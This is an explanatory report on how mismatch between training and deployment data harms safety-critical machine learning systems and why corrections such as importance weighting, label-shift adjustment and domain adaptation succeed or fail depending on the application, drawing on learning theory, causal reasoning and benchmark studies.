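# Correcting mismatched training data in safety-critical machine learning: why what works depends on the application

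## What is distribution mismatch, and what kinds of correction exist?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. In its most common form, supervised learning, a team collects inputs such as camera images, X-rays or sensor readings, attaches the correct answer (the label) to each, and fits a model that maps inputs to labels. The training distribution is the population these examples come from, and the deployment distribution is the population of cases the system handles in use. Distribution mismatch, also called distribution shift, is any difference between the two.

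Mismatch matters most in safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report by a US expert committee, defines these as systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Mismatch is dangerous partly because machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, *Failing Loudly*, 2018), giving no warning when they receive input they were not built for. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a fox as one or the other.

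Researchers have devised many corrections, which are methods applied before or after a model's release to reduce the harm from mismatch. A correction that helps in one application often does nothing in another, and sometimes makes the model worse. This report examines why, and whether a team working on a car, a scanner or an aircraft can predict which correction will help.

### What learning theory promises

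A team can estimate how often a finished classifier errs by counting its mistakes on n fresh labelled examples. The measured error is an average of n yes-or-no outcomes, so its standard deviation is at most √(0.25/n). The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* calculates that about 10,000 test examples put the measured error within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence. That figure relies on a large-sample approximation. A stricter calculation that holds for any finite sample gives about 15,000.

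Learning theory can also bound, before any test, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population. For a given class of models, the bound shrinks roughly as √(VC/n), where n is the number of training examples and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how flexible the class is. These bounds are far too pessimistic for deep neural networks. They can require trillions of examples where thousands do well in practice, so most practitioners rely on the test set instead.

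Both results hold for any distribution, but only if the training examples, test examples and future cases are all drawn independently from the *same* one. Counting errors on 10,000 daytime images gives an estimate of the error rate on daytime images. Using ten times as many would make that estimate more precise but would not help estimate the error rate at night. The National Academies warn that algorithms and theory built on a single fixed distribution break down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real applications.

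A better theory could cover the changed distribution too, but only with further assumptions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another textbook chapter, gives a deliberately absurd example in which, from tomorrow, everything people called a cat is a dog, and the reverse. The pictures stay the same, so no number of unlabelled pictures could reveal the change, yet a classifier with 2% error would now have 98%. Every correction therefore depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. Given such an assumption, theorists can bound the deployment error by the sum of the training error, a distance between the training and deployment inputs, and a term for how well any single model could do on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this last term cannot be estimated from the available data, and that reducing the distance between the inputs may not be enough on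 its own.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Write P for the training distribution, Q for the deployment distribution, X for the input and Y for the label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, which statisticians call covariates, changes (P(X) ≠ Q(X)), but the relation of label to input stays the same (P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X)). For example, a model might learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then have to sort cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but a drawing of a cat should still be labeled "cat".

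In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) but P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). Medical researchers call this prevalence shift. For example, flu is common in January and rare in July, but its symptoms are much the same in both months. Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift fits better when the input causes the label.

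Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical example of label shift, a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones at two clinics. If one patient in ten is sick at the first clinic, half of those with the symptom have the disease. If one in a hundred is sick at the second, only about 8% of those with the symptom have it. Covariate shift assumes that this probability stays the same, so label shift usually breaks its assumption. Both assumptions can hold at once when the input determines the label with certainty. In that case, *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends methods built for label shift, because a short list of labels is much easier to handle than a set of images.

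Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X). For example, people in different regions of the United States use different names for the same fizzy drink, and the criteria for diagnosing mental illness change over time. Label shift also alters P(Y|X), as the clinic example shows, but the new label frequencies are enough to work out that change. The term concept shift is best kept for changes that no new set of label frequencies can explain. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include the arrival of entirely new classes, such as the fox above.

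A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in training data but not in deployment. For such a feature S, P(Y|S) ≠ P(Y) in training but Q(Y|S) = Q(Y) in deployment. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied mainly on snow in the background to identify bears. The relation between the whole image and the label may not have changed, since a bear on grass is still a bear. The fault lies in the system's choice of evidence. Standard training minimises the average error on the training data, so it does not favour fur over snow if both predict the label.

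*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a more expensive case. A startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men collected blood from patients and, for the healthy comparison group, from university students. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. The company asked the textbook's writers for help, and they judged that conventional methods were unlikely to fix the data.

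Real deployments combine these kinds of mismatch. A hospital that installs a model trained elsewhere may have a different scanner, sicker patients and radiologists who use a different threshold for calling a scan abnormal.

### Where mismatch comes from

A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For a driver assistance system, that might be freeways in daylight and good weather. The National Academies name three causes of mismatch, the first of which is that the training data covers some of these conditions poorly and the system then encounters them. In their example, a model trained only on stop signs photographed in ordinary conditions would struggle with stop signs photographed in harsh ones. They also report that a robot's success at grasping objects fell drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed.

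The second cause is training on simulated data. Teams use simulation because dangerous situations are rare and hard to film, but a simulated world is always simpler than the real one. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

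Third, rare cases can become common. Standard training lowers the average error partly by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. If a model errs on 2% of common cases and 20% of rare ones, its overall error is 2.9% when rare cases make up 5% of the data and 9.2% when they make up 40%. The National Academies say this often happens when medical imaging systems move from a university hospital to one that serves, for example, veterans or people in rural areas.

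The list omits some causes of mismatch, such as camera lenses that wear and produce degraded images. A model can even cause its own mismatch. For example, if a lender's model approves everyone who wears formal shoes, applicants will soon buy them.

### The families of correction

The most direct remedy is to find the conditions that the training set covers poorly and collect or simulate labelled examples of them.

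Importance weighting keeps the training data but weights each example by how common it is in deployment relative to training. If night driving is 5% of the training set and 20% of actual use, each night image counts four times. For images, the ratio Q(X)/P(X) isn't known directly, so a team trains a second classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs and calculates the weights from its output. This requires deployment inputs, but not their labels. Every kind of deployment input must also have had some chance of appearing in training, because weighting can't make up for missing examples. A version for label shift weights whole classes instead. It estimates the new class frequencies from the model's predictions on deployment inputs and its known pattern of mistakes.

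Augmentation alters training examples, for instance their colour, brightness or background, to cover variation the team expects in deployment. Domain adaptation trains with data from the deployment distribution, usually unlabelled, and typically pushes the model towards internal features that are similar for training and deployment data. Domain generalisation uses no deployment data. The team trains on several known environments, say five hospitals, in the hope that what works in all of them will work in a sixth.

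Fine-tuning on local labels continues training a model on a modest number of labelled examples from the place of use. Many papers classify this as transfer learning. Recalibration adjusts only the output probabilities or the decision threshold, so that events the model rates at 90% happen 90% of the time. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits just two numbers, so very little data is enough. The National Academies stress that this data should resemble the deployment distribution as closely as possible. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs as they arrive.

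The last family of corrections limits where the model acts and leaves the model itself unchanged. A manufacturer can restrict a system to its operational design domain and add a detector that hands over control when the system leaves that domain. The detector can use satellite positioning to identify the road type and a camera to detect fog. The model can also reject individual inputs that look unfamiliar. But the fog detector is often a learned component that makes its own mistakes, and rejecting only low-confidence predictions lets some unfamiliar inputs through because, as Tamang and colleagues explain, models can be highly confident about inputs unlike their training data.

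What a team can obtain from the place of use narrows the choice before any question of accuracy comes up.

| Correction | What it needs from the deployment distribution | Labels on that data? | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Examples of the missing conditions, real or simulated | Yes | Training |
| Importance weighting | A sample of inputs | No | Training |
| Augmentation | No data, but knowledge of what will vary | No | Training |
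| Domain adaptation | A sample of inputs | Usually no | Training |
| Domain generalisation | Nothing; it needs several labelled training environments | No | Training |
| Fine-tuning on local labels | A modest sample | Yes | Before local release |
| Recalibration | A small sample | Usually yes | After training |
| Test-time adaptation | The stream of inputs during use | No | During use |
| Refusing or restricting use | A statement of the permitted conditions; examples from outside them if a detector is to be trained | For the detector, yes | During use |

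Time, the cost of labels and regulation narrow the choice further.

### Measuring how much a correction helps

A raw gain is hard to interpret. Fifteen points may be nearly everything there was to win, or a small part of it. The share of the gap closed puts the gain in proportion:

share of the gap closed = (corrected score − uncorrected score) / (score of a model trained on labelled deployment data − uncorrected score)

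Suppose a model scores 50 in deployment without correction and 65 with it, and a model trained on labelled deployment data scores 75. The correction has closed 15 points of the 25-point gap, or 60%. If the corrected model had scored 45, the share would be −20%, meaning the correction made the model worse. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as average error, because both differences change sign.

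This measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the uncorrected model scores 74 and the reference model 75, a half-point gain due to chance looks like closing half the gap. Chance can easily produce a difference of that size, since by the standard deviation formula above, accuracy measured on 400 cases can be uncertain by about five points either way. The reference model's score is also not a fixed upper limit, because it depends on how many labelled deployment examples the model had.

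Scores from different fields are still hard to compare directly. Tamang and colleagues list applied studies that report accuracy for some tasks, the overlap between predicted and true regions for image segmentation, average numerical error for machine faults, and rates of true and false alarms for network intrusions. Ten points on one scale have no equivalent on another. Reporting the share of the gap closed removes the units, but it doesn't account for the different harms of errors such as a missed tumour and unnecessary braking.

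A high share of correct predictions does not mean that a system is safe either. The National Academies report that, as of the end of 2024, the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, was 97.0% accurate, while engineers commonly require a whole safety-critical system to make no more than one error in a billion. Existing learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so other sensors and safeguards must close the rest. How much they must contribute depends on the application, because the risk that society will tolerate varies with the field, the environment and the people exposed.

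## Why does a correction that suits one kind of mismatch fail on another?

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be written as P(X) × P(Y|X), the frequency of each input times the chance of each label given that input, or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), the frequency of each label times the distribution of inputs with that label. The two classic corrections each use deployment data to update one factor and keep the other from training. Importance weighting for covariate shift updates P(X) and keeps P(Y|X), while label-shift correction updates P(Y) and keeps P(X|Y). Each goes wrong if the factor it keeps has changed, and this change is often impossible to detect from unlabelled deployment data.

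### How importance weighting works

Suppose a team wants the model that will make the fewest errors in deployment, but has labels only for training data. Write L(x) for a model's average loss (its penalty for errors) on inputs of kind x. The model's average loss in deployment is then

Σ Q(x) L(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × L(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by Q(x)/P(x), so the team can estimate it from the labels it has. The derivation relies on the covariate shift assumption in one step, where it uses the same L(x) on both sides. L(x) depends on which labels go with x, so this step is valid only if P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this correction in 2000.

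For example, a carmaker has 10,000 labelled road images, 100 of them in fog, and expects fog in 30% of deployment. Each fog image gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each clear image gets 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The fog images now carry 30% of the total weight, matching deployment, but one mislabelled fog image does as much damage as 42 mislabelled clear ones. The weighting also makes estimates less precise. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. Here it falls from 10,000 to about 1,053, so the uncertainty in a measured error rate rises from at most half a percentage point to about one and a half.

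The effective sample size falls steeply as the rare condition gets rarer. If only one of the 10,000 images showed fog, it would have a weight of 3,000 and the effective sample size would be about 11. With no fog images, the weight would be 0.30/0, which is undefined, and the weighted data would represent only the clear 70% of driving. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out that a team may reasonably prefer the biased result of standard training to a weighted result that is right on average but very noisy.

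Even when the assumption holds and the data is plentiful, weighting may not improve the model. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of Columbia University course slides, gives the argument, which goes back to Shimodaira. If the family of models includes one that gives the true probability of each label for every input, that model has the lowest expected loss on each input under the usual logarithmic loss, so it is also best for any mixture of inputs. Given enough data, standard training finds it without weights. Weights matter when the family is too simple to be right for every input. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve will be wrong for some inputs, and the weights determine which ones.

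### Why the weights fade in deep networks

Deep networks are rarely too simple in this sense, since they can usually fit every label in the training set. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting affects such networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and that share.

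Another comparison covered 17 different weightings of the training data, each represented by the majority vote of nine networks trained from different random starting points. The 17 majority votes agreed on 82% of test images on average. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed on 78%. Changing the weights by a factor of hundreds therefore made no more difference than changing the starting point.

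Once a network classifies a training example correctly, its loss on that example is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the network's output favours the right answer. A weight of 256 changes the loss to 256 × e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 5.5)), which has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. If training continues, the margins grow without limit, so a fixed 5.5 matters less and less. Earlier proofs for linear networks show that the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of this fading for deep models.

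The most extreme weights still affected BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases, until it had made more than 100 passes over the training data. Practitioners normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights would still influence a typical run. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also preserved some of the effect, presumably because it stops the margins from growing forever. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. The strength of the team's correction therefore depends on when training stops and how large the penalty is, neither of which is related to how common fog is.

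Byrd and Lipton tested weights on whole classes, not on conditions such as fog, but the algebra is the same for any fixed weight. A network that already labels all 100 fog images correctly would gain little from having them counted 30 times, but it would gain from seeing different fog images. In their experiments, networks trained with fewer examples of one class predicted that class less often, and weighting didn't undo this.

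### How label-shift correction works

Lipton and colleagues introduce label shift with a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. The model hasn't changed, so the patients must have, and the clinic needs to know how common pneumonia is now.

Under label shift, the X-rays of sick patients look as they always did, so the model flags the same share of sick patients as before (its sensitivity). It also clears the same share of healthy ones (its specificity). If π is the prevalence in deployment, then

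share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

The team can count the flags, and it can measure sensitivity and specificity on labelled training data that it held back. That leaves one unknown:

π = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 might be built where 5% of patients are sick. It would flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of patients there. If it flags 22% in deployment, the new prevalence is (0.22 − 0.10)/0.80 = 15%.

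Bayes' rule then updates the individual scores. A patient's odds of disease are the odds before anyone looks at the image, multiplied by how much more likely that image is for a sick patient than for a healthy one. Label shift changes only the odds before the image, from 5/95 to 15/85, so everyone's odds go up by a factor of about 3.35. A patient the model rated at 30% should now be rated at 59%.

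With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The team solves them together using the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true frequencies if label shift holds, every class in deployment also appears in training, and the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. The model may otherwise be biased or inaccurate, but a weak one magnifies noise. With sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the denominator above falls to 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes five points in the prevalence.

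The idea is older than modern machine learning. Lipton and colleagues trace their estimator to a 1966 epidemiology paper, and in 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a procedure for adjusting a classifier's outputs to new label frequencies. In the 2018 experiments, which used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, corrected models predicted better than uncorrected ones. However, the researchers created the shifts by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. The experiments therefore show that the method works when its assumption is true, but they don't measure how often it is true in a hospital. Lipton and colleagues also warn that the correction can make a classifier worse when no shift has occurred, and suggest testing for a shift first.

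Their method retrains the model with class weights, so the weights' effect can again fade. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 10 passes, but Byrd and Lipton found that some networks took up to 200 passes to settle and that the benefit of the weights wore off during training. Multiplying the odds avoids this problem because it acts on the finished model's outputs, but it requires those outputs to be accurate probabilities.

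### One set of images, three explanations

The calculation above turned a flagged share of 22% into a prevalence of 15%. It would have given the same result whatever caused the extra flags, since any share between 10% and 90% corresponds to some prevalence. The extra flags could just as plausibly have come from a new scanner at the hospital that makes healthy patients look abnormal more often, or from family doctors who have started using the same model and now refer more of the patients it flags. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients in each case.

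| | Training | Disease is more common | New scanner | Doctors refer on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are sick | 50 | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| Sick patients flagged | 45 | 135 | 45 | 71 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 95 | 85 | 175 | 149 |
| All patients flagged | 140 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is sick | 32% | 61% | 20% | 32% |
| What should happen to a flagged patient's score | | Go up | Go down | Stay the same |

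If the disease has become more common, the label shift assumption holds and the correction is right. If doctors are referring patients because of the flag, the mismatch is a covariate shift. A flagged patient is as likely to be sick as before, so the scores need no change. With the new scanner, specificity has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.82, so neither the label shift nor the covariate shift assumption holds. The best remedy is to make the new images look like the old ones or to recalibrate the scores with local labels.

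Applying the label-shift correction to the new scanner would add to the 80 false alarms per thousand patients that the scanner has already introduced. Suppose the clinic flags every patient with a score above 20%. The correction multiplies the odds by 3.35, so the clinic would then flag everyone whose original score was above about 7%.

Examining the unlabelled images more closely might not help. Suppose the new scanner makes about one healthy patient in ten look exactly like a sick one. The specificity then falls to 0.82, and the images as a whole are identical to those expected at a prevalence of 15%. No test on those images can distinguish the two causes, however many images there are. Less extreme changes do leave traces that some statistical tests look for. But labelling a few images would quickly reveal the cause. Among 30 flagged patients, about 18 would be sick if the disease had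 become more common, and about 6 if the scanner had caused the change.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure of importance weighting. In its hypothetical case, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does well at one hospital and badly at another. The team sees that the inputs differ and weights the training data accordingly. This has little effect because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each. P(Y|X) has changed along with P(X), and the right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

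### What the theory of domain adaptation guarantees

Weighting is no help when a model trained on photographs must sort cartoons. Domain adaptation is an attempt to deal with such cases, and much of it rests on the three-part bound outlined earlier, which comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error that shrinks as the data grows, the bound is

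e_Q(h) ≤ e_P(h) + D + λ.

Here e_Q(h) is model h's error in deployment, and e_P(h) is its error on the training distribution, which the team can measure.

D measures the distance between the training inputs and the deployment inputs. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the deployment inputs, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models. The team can estimate it from unlabelled samples. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that D also depends on how flexible the models are. If every model in the family gives the same answer for all inputs, D is zero. If the family contains every possible function, D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs.

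λ is the lowest total error, training plus deployment, that any single model in the family can achieve. It measures whether the two tasks are compatible at all. If λ is large, no model does well on both, and good performance in training gives no reason to expect it in deployment.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in deployment. That rate is at most D higher than the rate at which they disagree in training, and that training rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

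The fog example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model is right on every clear image and wrong on every foggy one. If 1% of training images and 30% of deployment images are foggy, its error is 1% in training and 30% in deployment. If only the amount of fog differs, D can be as high as 0.29, and λ is zero if some model in the family is right on both clear and foggy images. The bound is then 1% + 29% + 0 = 30%, which equals the deployment error. But for photographs and cartoons, which a network can easily tell apart, D is close to 1, so the bound only limits the error to at most about 100%.

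### When matching the features backfires

The bound explains why domain adaptation aims for similar internal features. A team can measure D on those features instead of the raw images, and if the features of photographs and cartoons have the same distribution, D is zero. The best-known method trains two networks against each other. One is trained to predict from the features whether an input came from training or deployment, and the other is trained to produce features that make this impossible while still predicting the training labels. Training them together reduces the first two terms of the bound.

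The third term can rise in the meantime, because λ now refers to the best model that uses the new features. Zhao and colleagues give a small example. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ is zero. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the deployment inputs gives features that match perfectly, with both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in training and the lower half in deployment. Any model that uses these features is wrong about each value in exactly one of the two sets, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a model with no training errors gets every deployment case wrong.

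The team would not be able to measure the problem, because the training error is zero and the features match. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also gives examples in which standard training on the training data alone does better than matching the features. It adds that converting the data to features can discard information that the deployment task needs, even if the training task does not need it.

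The example depends on an unlucky choice of features, but a difference in label frequencies causes errors even with the best choice. If the features have the same distribution in training and deployment, a model built on them must flag the same share of patients in both. If 5% of patients are sick in training and 15% in deployment, the model's two error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points. A model with no errors in training flags 5% of patients in both places, so in deployment it misses at least two thirds of the sick.

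Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which also covers features that match only partly:

e_P + e_Q ≥ ½ × (d_labels − d_features)².

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the label frequencies differ by at least as much as the features do, the result sets a minimum total error that rises as the features match more closely. For prevalences of 5% and 15% and perfectly matched features, the formula gives a minimum of only about one percentage point, while direct counting gives 10. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest possible. Even so, a follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls the standard approach "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ, and proposes matching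 the features within each class instead.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the standard method on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits whose label frequencies differ. Accuracy on the deployment digits rose for fewer than 10 iterations, then declined slowly while accuracy on the training digits kept improving. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that the decline was greater where label frequencies differed more. This fits the theory, though the digit collections differ in other ways too. In practice, a team with no deployment labels cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so it doesn't know when to stop training.

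The theorem shows that a closer match between features is not always better. It does not show that matching is worse than doing nothing, since an uncorrected model may have a deployment error well above the minimum, and matching may still reduce it.

### What cause and effect suggest

Unlabelled data often can't show which factor changed, so a team needs some other reason to believe that one of them stayed the same. The direction of cause and effect can provide one. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces an effect is independent of how common each cause is. If causes become more or less frequent, there is then no reason to expect the mechanism to change. One of the paper's examples is splicing, the process by which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery may be much the same in different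 species even though their genomes differ.

Covariate shift is the natural assumption in causal prediction, where the inputs cause the label. Suppose a clinic predicts heart disease from age, smoking and blood pressure. If its patients get older, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the risk for a smoker of a given age and blood pressure should stay the same. Importance weighting is then a suitable correction, if the model needs one.

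Label shift is the natural assumption in anticausal prediction, where the label causes the inputs. For example, pneumonia causes the signs seen on an X-ray. If pneumonia becomes more common, P(Y) changes, but the way it looks on an X-ray should not, so the odds correction applies.

Confusing the two directions can make a correct model wrong. Suppose a disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, and a model predicts these risks correctly. In a population where 20% of people smoke, 8% get the disease, and in one where 60% smoke, 14% do. The model needs no correction in the second population, because it already gives more people the higher score. A team that sees the prevalence rise from 8% to 14% and applies the label-shift correction would multiply everyone's odds by 1.87. Smokers would then have a predicted risk of 32% and non-smokers 9%. The average predicted risk would be about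 23% instead of the true 14%, because the correction counts the extra smokers twice.

Causal direction also affects how much unlabelled data can help. In causal prediction, P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X) if the independence assumption is right. The team can then use more unlabelled inputs to learn which cases are common, but not how risky each case is. In anticausal prediction, unlabelled inputs can also help the team estimate P(Y|X). For example, images of two diseases may form two clusters, and the gap between them suggests where to draw the boundary even if few images are labelled.

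Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by reanalysing published results on semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data from a single distribution. They sorted the datasets by causal direction. Among the regression datasets, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal ones (p = 0.016) and made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). Among 26 classification datasets, it helped on several anticausal ones and produced no significant gain on the three causal ones. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the researchers describe their sorting of the classification datasets as subjective and only three of those datasets were causal. A p-value of 0.016 is also the lowest that seven datasets can produce with their test. A later review, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), reports similar results for language tasks.

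Knowing the causal direction doesn't settle which correction to use. The new scanner in the table belongs to an anticausal problem, yet it changed P(X|Y) and left P(Y) the same. Schölkopf and colleagues say the team must first work out whether P(Y) or P(X|Y) has changed. The methods they sketch for doing so need further assumptions, for instance that the effect equals some function of the cause plus random noise of a known shape. The independence assumption can also fail. Lipton and colleagues note that if some unobserved factor influences both inputs and label, neither covariate shift nor label shift holds. Poverty, for example, might affect both a patient's blood pressure and their risk of heart disease through diet. If the second clinic serves a poorer area, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) may all change together. Butler and colleagues believe such joint changes are more common in healthcare than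 pure ones.

Many models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking, which causes it, and weight loss, which results from it. If a health service widens its screening programme, it will find some cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. The link between cancer and weight loss then weakens, while smoking is as dangerous as before. Giving each patient a single training weight or changing everyone's odds by the same factor cannot correct this, because the model needs to rely less on weight loss while still relying on smoking.

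*Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) develops a method for models with both kinds of input. The method requires the team to know in advance which inputs are causes and which are effects. The paper defends this requirement on the grounds that covariate shift is also an untestable assumption, and that anyone who relies on it is already making a claim about causes.

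## Does any method win across many datasets?

Each correction depends on an assumption that a team often cannot check, but researchers can run many corrections on many datasets and see which does best. Large comparisons have appeared since 2020, and no method has done best on every dataset. Some apparent wins also resulted from how the researchers ran the test.

### Well-tuned standard training is hard to beat

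By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation methods, but their papers used different datasets, networks and tuning, so it was unclear whether the gains came from the methods or the conditions. To compare methods under the same conditions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They ran standard training and eight other methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all but one environment, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. Each method got the same tuning budget of 20 random settings, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

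Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%. No method beat standard training by more than about two points on any single dataset, but one that gives more weight to the environments with the most errors scored 7.5 points below it on DomainNet, a large collection of images in different styles.

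Their standard training also beat the best published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this. They started from a pretrained network and augmented the images with random crops, flips and colour changes on all datasets except the two of digits. Pretraining and augmentation can both reduce the harm from mismatch, so the baseline already included substantial correction. The study mainly shows that the more elaborate methods add little to pretraining and augmentation.

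The results also depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings. In Coloured MNIST, one of the digit datasets, the handwritten digits are red or green. Colour predicts the label in training, but the relation reverses in the hidden environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed for such cases, to find features that make the same final classifier best in every environment. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0%. With settings chosen on labelled data from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. IRM therefore helped only when the researchers had labels from the place of use, and a team with such labels could also fine-tune on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings.

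They also question some of the datasets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would just label a few. They suggest that images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities, would be more useful tests.

### Nineteen methods and three kinds of mismatch

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared a wider range of approaches by training over 85,000 models with 19 methods: five network designs, four sets of hand-designed augmentations, one learned augmentation, five domain generalisation methods, two adaptive methods, and two ways of learning features in advance, including pretraining on ImageNet.

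Four of the six datasets show simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys, under controlled conditions. The other two, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world mismatches that Koh and colleagues released in 2020. A 2021 extension of WILDS added unlabelled data for domain adaptation. The task in Camelyon17 is to tell whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour, using slides from several hospitals. The task in iWildCam is to identify animals photographed by fixed cameras.

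For each dataset, the researchers chose a label, such as shape, and a second attribute, such as colour. They controlled which combinations appeared in training. All combinations were equally common in the test data, except in the tests on unseen hospitals and cameras, which used the splits supplied with WILDS.

| Mismatch | Example in the training data | Best methods overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Almost all hearts are red | Learned augmentation |
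| Scarce data | Red shapes of any kind are rare | Pretraining |
| Unseen data | There are no red shapes | Pretraining and the usual ImageNet augmentation |

The learned augmentation used CycleGAN, a network that redraws an image with a different value of one attribute, such as turning a red heart blue. This supplies the combinations that the training data lacks, so colour no longer predicts shape. However, the team must already know which attribute is misleading and have it labelled in the training images. Pretraining doesn't require this knowledge. Wiles and colleagues suggest that it helps because the network has already learned to ignore changes such as those in scale and colour.

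The overall rankings don't show the large differences between datasets. Pretraining did best on the simple objects when some attribute values were missing from training. On slides from an unseen hospital, the best results came from augmentation or from DANN, the adversarial method that makes features from different environments indistinguishable. On images from unseen cameras, changing the network design worked best. With smaller training sets, hand-designed augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

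Even the same images could give different results when the question changed. Wiles and colleagues found that methods varied in accuracy when naming a shape in a colour missing from training, but that every method was almost perfect when naming the colour of a shape missing from training. They conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone, though some researchers have since tried to learn the choice from past results. Wiles and colleagues recommend using pretraining and augmentations that imitate the expected variation, and learning the augmentation if nobody can write it by hand.

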